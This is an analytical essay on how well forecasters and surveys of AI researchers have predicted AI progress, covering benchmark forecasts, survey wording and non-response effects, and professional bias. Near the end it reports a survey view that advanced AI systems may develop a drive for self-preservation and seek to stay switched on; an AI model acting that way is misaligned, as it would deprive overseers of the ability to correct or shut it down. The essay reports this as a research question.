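
Both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (mathematics problems, general knowledge, and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

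| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' figures have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists' 0.58, where lower is better. The specialists were less wrong, but both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

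Across all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the specialists' expectation of rapid change made them less accurate on subjects other than AI. Their median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024. The superforecasters said 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. On all of these questions the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Few of the specialists were AI specialists. Hadshar counts only nine who forecast a date for advanced AI in the same tournament, and only five who gave the chance that AGI would exist by 2030.

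As in Tetlock's study, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The institute notes that the questions favored these rules, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

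The institute had also hoped to use scores on short-term forecasts to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. But it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and the risk they assigned to human extinction or other catastrophes, so readers can't use these scores to choose between optimists and pessimists about AI.

### The LEAP questions that AI has overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began only in the summer of 2025, but AI has already passed some of the levels that its members forecast for the end of 2026 or later. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gives figures for several of these forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published the median forecasts for the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would need. FrontierMath consists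 of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming contests.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% at the end of 2025 |
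| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% |

Both benchmark forecasts missed by a wide margin. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI had more than doubled the score Todd forecast with a year still left in the forecast period, and most panelists had forecast a lower score than he did. The revenue forecast was much closer, and a Brier-style penalty for the error on work tasks would be very small.

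Todd also says most people underestimated growth in the time horizon, since they expected about three hours by the end of the year and AI reached that in the spring. The published medians support this less clearly, because the May result had passed the public's forecast but not the experts' or the superforecasters'. With more than seven months left, though, both of those forecasts looked likely to prove too low.

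The forecasters seem to have given too little weight to a recent speed-up in progress. When the panel began answering on 20 April, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would require a doubling about every seven months. Todd forecast six hours, which requires a doubling about every four months. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a forecast between the older, slower trend and the faster one, which then continued.

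He gives a second reason that applies to any test scored in percentages. When a system's score rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. People who see a score rise by two points tend to expect another two, so the larger gains that follow look sudden.

Respondents to a separate survey avoided these mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their forecasts of benchmark results for the end of 2025. At the time of the survey, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3 model. Their median forecast was 40%, and the best score turned out to be 40.7%. Months after that survey, Todd forecast a score of 32% for a date one year later, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering,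 and fairly close on two other benchmarks, but they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. So it was possible to forecast AI progress in 2025 quite well from public information, though people who answer such a survey probably follow AI more closely than most.

### The forecast about unsolved mathematics

The largest error appears to be one that AI researchers made about mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The final analysis included 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

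On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved such a problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down, with the motion becoming infinitely violent in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

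The forecast has already failed if the proof is right. OpenAI's system spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) explains that the theorem is correct if the code compiles and faithfully represents the problem. The computer can't check the second condition, so people still have to confirm that the code states the problem the prize committee had in mind. The proof deals with a fluid under an external force, which OpenAI says the official problem allows.

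People had hardly begun to check the 166-page paper in early September. In *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it. He still listed the result as "to be confirmed" in November. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years of scrutiny before it accepts a solution, so an official verdict could not come before late 2028.

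The forecast would look much too late even if this proof failed. The Riemann hypothesis proof that Anthropic's Alpöge published in November is a second candidate. An AI system had also disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician writes that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October, though this claim relies largely on OpenAI's own announcement.

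Forecasters on LEAP had come closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Their median date was therefore at least 14 years earlier than that of the AI researchers who had answered the AI Impacts survey less than a year before. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since helping with a proof is easier than finding one. But LEAP's experts hardly expected a solution in 2026, and neither did Todd, who gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the question resolves as "yes", his penalty will be 0.86. He had assumed a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas.

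### How far to trust Todd's ranking

Based on this evidence, Todd thinks that over the past 18 months superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind events, AI experts were less far behind, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly ahead. There are several reasons to be careful with his ranking.

Todd was a participant and had a stake in the finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI, because it makes his much-criticised article of March 2025 look cautious. But he reports his own failures in detail, including the 7%. He says that of his formal forecasts on LEAP, three fell within his stated ranges and two were much too slow.

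The timing of his review matters more. A benchmark record can only go up, so AI can pass a forecast for December before December arrives, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline. Suppose forecasters with no bias answered ten questions that close at the end of 2026, and were too low on five and too high on five. By October, AI might already have passed all five low forecasts. The other five questions would still be open, so a reviewer would find only forecasts that were too low. Todd does discuss some open questions, and mentions that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. The timing also can't explain a score of 53% where he had forecast 23%. But it probably makes the forecasts as a group look more biased toward slow progress than they will when all the questions have closed.

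The questions also favour benchmarks, on which companies work hard to improve their scores because they use them to compare their products. In the 2022 tournament, participants underestimated AI on benchmarks and overestimated two technologies that needed factories and customers. Scoring LEAP's forecasts of robots or power consumption might have revealed smaller errors, or errors in the other direction.

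The six questions also amount to fewer than six independent tests, because better reasoning models affected every outcome. They raised scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, lengthened the time horizon, helped to produce the mathematical proofs and attracted the customers behind the revenue. Unbiased forecasters would have a one in 64 chance of being too low on all six questions if they were unrelated, and a one in two chance if one development drove all the outcomes. Todd's explanation, that he and others misjudged whether a single trend would continue, suggests that the true chance is closer to one in two.

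Superforecasters' place at the bottom of the ranking may already be out of date. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the year in which AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Anyone who had assumed from the 2022 tournament's results that experts would forecast faster progress than superforecasters would have had the order wrong.

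A ranking by direction also misses overconfidence, which is common both to forecasters who expect too much and to those who expect too little. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) reviewed forecasts from readers of his website, whom he had asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to various questions about AI. For a question about how well an AI system would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question, among people who expected AGI soon and people who did not. Among LEAP's experts, too, the differences between forecasts are about as large as the uncertainty each expert reports.

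### The record of company leaders

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders is the hardest part of his ranking to check, because leaders rarely give a probability or define what they are predicting. Some of their predictions that included a date have clearly failed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 Elon Musk suggested AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Months after that deadline, the best system succeeded 80% of the time only on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half.

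Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). The deadline passed in September 2025. He didn't specify whose code he meant, which matters because programmers at an AI company use these tools far more than the software industry as a whole. His forecast was wrong for the industry. A defender could say that he was describing his own company and was a little early, and no scoring rule can settle which reading is fair.

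Amodei also said at Davos in January 2025 that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. This is the most important of the three predictions, and its deadline is the end of 2027.

Todd's rule of thumb, that what leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months, fits errors of this size. But it isn't obvious how to extend it to longer forecasts. AI that a chief executive promises in three years should arrive in three to four years if leaders are typically up to a year late, but in three to nine if things typically take up to three times as long as they say. The 18 months of data isn't enough to tell which is right, so anyone who uses the rule to correct a leader's date for AGI has to assume one or the other.

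Leaders who were right are also easy to find once the outcome is known. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but public figures make many predictions. A fair score would have to include all of Schmidt's and all of Marcus's, from a list fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

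Even forecasts that seemed extreme at the time have been too low on revenue. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

### Jobs and growth

Forecasters, including those who underestimated progress on the benchmarks, did much better at predicting AI's effects on the wider economy, which matter most to the public. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and most other forecasters agreed. He finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

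It is hard to know how much credit to give forecasters who correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on jobs by 2026. The no-change rule gives the same forecast, and so would someone who had never heard of AI. A forecaster who expected modest AI and a modest effect on jobs was right about jobs partly because two errors cancelled out. She underestimated how capable AI would become, and she would have overestimated how much AI that capable would change the economy. Her success in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that she will be right about jobs in 2035.

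The errors have also changed direction. The early predictions whose dates Armstrong and Sotala could check were all too early, while most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored since 2022 were too late. The early errors may have contributed to the later ones. Hadshar's summary of the arguments in the 2022 tournament lists the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI, including Ray Kurzweil's, as a reason to expect it later. That was a sensible lesson at the time, but it moved forecasts in the wrong direction just as progress was about to speed up. A forecaster who now chooses earlier dates because the 2022 and 2025 panels expected progress to be too slow is taking the same kind of risk.

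## How survey wording and participation shape expert answers

In 2023, AI researchers gave two different dates for human-level AI, 2040 and 2057, when half of them answered a question in one format and half in another. If the same gap appeared between a survey of AI researchers and a survey of economists, it could easily be mistaken for a difference between the professions. A survey can lean in one direction even if every respondent is honest and well informed, so anyone who wants to attribute a difference between forecasts to a profession, a shareholding or a circle of colleagues first has to check that the questions were the same and that the people who replied were not unusual.

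### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the first two rounds, it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. From 2023, it added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the 2016 questions, and the later rounds kept the main ones. The last two columns of the table give the year when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

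| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published its latest survey results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. These answers, like those from the three earlier surveys, therefore predate AI's mathematical results of 2026. The group sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023 it reached 18,459 working addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

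### Naming a year or naming a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of question wording in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Every question about dates had two formats, and each respondent was randomly assigned one format throughout. Half of the respondents saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimated the probability that AI would have reached the milestone by each date. The other half saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach each probability.

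The two formats are different ways of asking about the same belief. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a researcher gives to AI reaching the milestone within *t* years. In the first format, researchers give *F*(10), *F*(20) and *F*(50). In the second, they give the values of *t* at which *F*(*t*) equals 10%, 50% and 90%. A researcher who says the chance reaches 50% in 17 years should therefore give at least 50% for 20 years. Because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, the beliefs of the two halves of the sample should differ on average only by chance.

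In 2023, the forecast chance of machines outperforming people at every task reached 50% in 17 years among respondents who named years and in 34 years among those who named probabilities. The earlier surveys had found a gap in the same direction. The 17-year gap in 2023 is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out and many researchers presumably reconsidered. The move still looks real, since even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

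Nobody knows which format comes closer to what people believe. Respondents asked for the year when a milestone becomes 90% likely may assume that it will eventually happen. Those shown a date 50 years away may take that as a normal time to wait. Many may have had no definite forecast until the survey asked for one. The 2023 survey also used both formats to ask about 39 narrower milestones, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. Respondents gave all but six of these at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so researchers should be able to tell by the mid-2030s which format produced the better forecasts.

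### Every task and every occupation

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made a much bigger difference. In 2023, 1,714 respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

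The answers about tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task a surgeon performs, including deciding what to do next, can do the surgeon's job. So the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Slow adoption can't explain the gap between the dates, because both questions were only about whether machines could do the work. Both also excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

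Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less strange than it is by describing the question about tasks as if it concerned AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Such a system could well arrive decades before one that outperforms everyone at everything, but the survey asked about every task.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could explain a 69-year gap only if respondents expected disasters severe enough to delay AI for decades. The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to do the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.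 Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably think of more obstacles than someone who is asked about tasks in general.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz argues that readers should treat the date for tasks as what researchers think, and 2116 as meaningless except in comparison with other answers to the same wording. A third estimate from the survey gives him some support. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. But this projection ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. It also depends on the same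 people's impressions of their field.

Comparing answers to the same wording over time can also mislead. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the occupations question would have concluded that researchers were becoming more sceptical. Some of the change could be chance, since the samples were small. In the December 2024 survey, the two dates were still 56 years apart.

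### Turning many answers into one date

The date in a headline such as "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" comes from an average of fitted curves, not from the middle respondent's answer. Grace and her colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, using a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. They then average the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

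The method of combining forecasts affects the result. Suppose three respondents each think AI has a constant chance of succeeding in any given year, and their 50% dates are 10, 20 and 100 years away. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% after about 23 years, while the median of their dates is 20 years away and the mean is 43. None of these figures is a mistake, but a newspaper that prints only one of them as "what experts think" leaves out how much the experts disagree.

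Combined forecasts for early dates need particular care because they can hide disagreement among respondents. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That figure could result from every respondent giving 10%, or from one in eight giving 80% and the rest giving 0%.

Curve fitting can also produce dates that respondents never gave. If a respondent puts the chance at 5% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50, her 50% date is extrapolated from the curve beyond her last answer. This extrapolation can happen only when respondents give probabilities, so the fitting may explain some of the gap between the two formats. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

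More respondents would not solve these problems. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, and a narrower margin of error around its combined forecast. Grace and her colleagues warn that the narrower margin reflects the larger sample, not closer agreement among respondents. The margin of error also excludes the effect of wording. A larger sample would make the date from each question format more precise, but would not remove the difference between the two dates.

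### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In 2025 LEAP had trouble with a question that gave panelists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030 instead of asking them for a date. The scenarios were labeled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and completes years of research in days or weeks.

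Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, although panelists had not stated how likely they thought each scenario was.

An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Two invented panelists, Eva and Finn, might both answer 23% for different reasons. Eva thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Finn is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of his colleagues will exaggerate it. Eva might also reasonably answer 0%, because that is the most likely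 result of the vote. The critic compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Somebody who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer 100%.

One of the LEAP report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied in the discussion that no instrument measures whether progress has been "rapid", and that a panel vote gives the institute a way to score and reward forecasters. The author also maintained that the results could be read as probabilities that a scenario would be the best match. This is partly right, because the share of the vote a forecaster expects a scenario to receive equals the chance that a randomly chosen panelist will pick it. But Finn's 23% is then the chance that such a panelist will call progress rapid, which is weak evidence of whether it will be.

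By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in its report and announcement, after further argument from a blogger called titotal. The report now said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's later question about AGI is easier to interpret, because a majority of the panel either will or will not agree by a given year that AGI exists.

The critic also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slowest assumed considerable progress, so respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described their view. Calling that scenario "slow" might also persuade respondents that they should expect at least that much progress. The author answered that "best match" included anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents believed AI had already reached that scenario. At least the programming part looks less ambitious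 than it did, because by May 2026 AI was completing three-hour software tasks with 80% success, though test problems are tidier than freelance jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute did not withdraw the scenarios, and it asked about timelines for "rapid AI progress" again in spring 2026. Every panelist saw the same three labels, so nobody can tell from the 2025 answers how much the labels influenced them. The institute could have measured this by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves after 2025. The author said that LEAP was already running other tests of wording.

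### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. *A major flaw* cites an experiment, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or one in 20. Others completed the phrase "1 in X" and were given the chances of events such as being struck by lightning as examples. Their median was one in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

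The experiment does not show that the smaller answer is correct. Tiny chances are awkward to express as percentages. One in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, and a person who means "very unlikely" may settle for a round number like 1% or 5%. The examples may distort answers too. Lightning strikes are rare and well documented, and a reader who has just seen a list of such events may assume that extinction is similarly unlikely. The odds format and the examples were introduced together, so comparing the two medians cannot separate their effects.

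The LEAP author called this a problem of measuring very low probabilities, distinct from framing in general. That seems right for timelines. Few people would be confused by "50%" versus "1 in 2", so the problem should have little effect on the usual median dates. It is more likely to affect answers near zero, such as an economist's estimate of the chance that AGI arrives next year. If one survey asks for that estimate in percentages and another in odds, we can learn very little from comparing them.

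### Who replies, and who does not

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in December 2024 did not reply. This could skew the results if their views differ from those of the researchers who did. Suppose half of the invited researchers expect human-level AI before 2045 and half expect it later. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second reply, the response rate is 10%, and three-quarters of the respondents expect human-level AI before 2045.

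AI Impacts looked for signs of such a problem by comparing response rates across groups, and Grace and her colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. Response rates matter because some groups disagree about dates. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so a survey that mostly reached one of these groups would give a misleading date. Grace and her colleagues also found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain that year's earlier dates.

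However, a demographic comparison would not detect the problem in the example if people with early and late timelines were spread evenly across countries, ages and types of employer, because every group would then respond at 10%.

The invitations offer some protection against selection bias because they described the survey as being about "progress in AI" and did not mention catastrophe, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to take part. Defenders of the survey add that differences of opinion rarely make one camp two or three times as likely as another to reply to an email. Both arguments are stronger for the survey's questions about risk than for its questions about dates, because someone who thinks AI is progressing quickly may well be keener to fill in a questionnaire about progress in AI.

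The most direct check for bias from non-response is to go back to people who did not answer. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) describe a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They worried that people who thought the whole subject confused would not take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, refused to answer because he considered the questionnaire biased. He thought that merely asking about imminent superintelligence showed a failure to understand how badly AI research had gone. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did, and the dates they gave were no sign that the majority who had not responded expected AI later.

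Three answers are too few to settle much, and people who respond to a personal appeal may be less hostile to the question than people who ignore it. Dreyfus would have been missing from the follow-up for the same reason he was missing from the survey.

Surveys can also miss people with early timelines. Portfolio reports that the December 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. These missing researchers are never invited, so a higher response rate would not bring them in. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether the combined date is too early or too late.

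Critics and defenders of the survey also disagree about how many people to ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 2023 survey with another that had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%, and argues that AI Impacts' methods were better in most respects. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought that even the 2023 survey's 15% response rate was too low, and estimated that AI Impacts had spent $138,000 paying participants. The commenter suggested inviting about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering each around $100. For the same money, AI Impacts could have paid 1,380 of them, a response rate of about 35%, though the sample would have been half the size and the margin of error wider.

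## Whether professional background shapes AI forecasts

People who disagree with other professions about AI may feel that it threatens their work, but that feeling does not show that their forecasts are biased. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), an informal survey of young mathematicians, contains a complaint about having to face "existential questions about a field we love", though its organisers warn that the survey is not rigorous.

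The hypothesis is that people give less weight to evidence when accepting it would lower the value of their skills, their field or the positions they have taken in public. It does not cover people who disagree only because their training or information differs.

Bias from professional background should appear in how people respond to new evidence. Suppose Nora has built her career on a rival to today's language models. She thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that larger language models will lead to AGI. She then sees an experimental result that is four times as likely if they will as if they won't. Counted in full, the result should move her to even odds, or 50%. If she protects her field by treating it as only twice as likely, she moves to 33%. But when an equally strong result goes against language models, she counts it in full and drops from 20% to 6%. A colleague who also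 starts at 20% but distrusts all such experiments would discount both results, moving to 33% after the first or 11% after the second. Nora's low starting forecast is therefore no evidence of bias. Her uneven treatment of the two results would be, but surveys that question people only once cannot detect it.

### Groups within the AI Impacts surveys

If spending years in AI research distorted forecasts, veterans should give different dates from newcomers. Grace and colleagues divided some of their 2023 respondents into quarters by years in the field, and again by number of citations. Forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task did not differ significantly by either measure. However, each quarter contained only 36 to 65 people, so the comparison could have missed a gap of several years.

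They also looked for links between forecasts and characteristics including work in industry or academia, and most showed no significant association. They published figures comparing the two sectors' forecasts of outcomes, but not of dates. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia. "Industry" here includes companies not involved in building the most advanced systems. Industry researchers were also only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

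Region mattered more. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else. Both groups publish at the same conferences, so a difference in profession is unlikely to explain the gap.

The surveys asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but did not measure familiarity with AI safety research. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median 9% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Two published tables for another breakdown appear to conflict, which makes it hard to use. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while in the other, the median for people who had thought more was 5%. Grace and her colleagues also note that people may think about a danger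 because they already worry about it.

Respondents expected machines to take over work like their own late, which looks like professional pride, but people also know the difficulties of their own job best. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They also expected machines to replace AI researchers later than truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons. Yet they revised their forecast for AI researchers substantially between 2022 and 2023. Among those who answered by naming years, the average date moved about 22 years earlier, after extreme answers were trimmed, while the date for surgeons moved six years and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. A late date has more room to fall, but people intent on protecting their occupation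 would be unlikely to revise its date the most.

AI researchers made their largest known forecasting error about mathematicians' work, when they predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem later than it did. Most of these researchers had no professional pride at stake in that question, so forecasts can be wrong even when professional pride isn't involved.

### The AAAI survey on scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research, which included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

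This fits the identity hypothesis. Scaling means applying more computing power and data to existing methods, which few universities can afford. If scaling is enough, a professor's ideas for new methods are worth less. But a professor who studies the weaknesses of current systems may also have good reasons for doubt, and we would expect the 76% figure in either case. Comparing people who work on rival methods with people who work on scaling would not show which explanation is right either, because researchers choose methods they already believe in.

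The AAAI figure is also not a forecast of a date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two figures add up to more than 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views. The poll is small and defines AGI loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Still, someone who doubts scaling has reason to expect AGI late only if they also expect breakthroughs to be slow.

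### Two ways of seeing AI

Differences between professional groups may reflect a deeper disagreement about what AI is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can switch them off if they misbehave. Those in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

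The table shows average agreement with three of the nine statements in the survey, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

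Safety researchers' answers differ clearly from those of the other groups, while academics and industry staff gave similar answers. If building AI for a living made people overrate current methods, industry staff should have had more faith in those methods than academics did, but they had slightly less. None of the answers is a predicted date, however, because Field's question about timelines was when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it.

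The groups are also tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so their averages may reflect the outlook of one programme more than that of the profession.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risks. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts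 for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety.

The survey included an experiment that could have helped to separate cause from effect. Each participant rated the nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. One text was an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of advanced AI. A *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction served as a comparison. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not significantly, and very different texts had similar effects.

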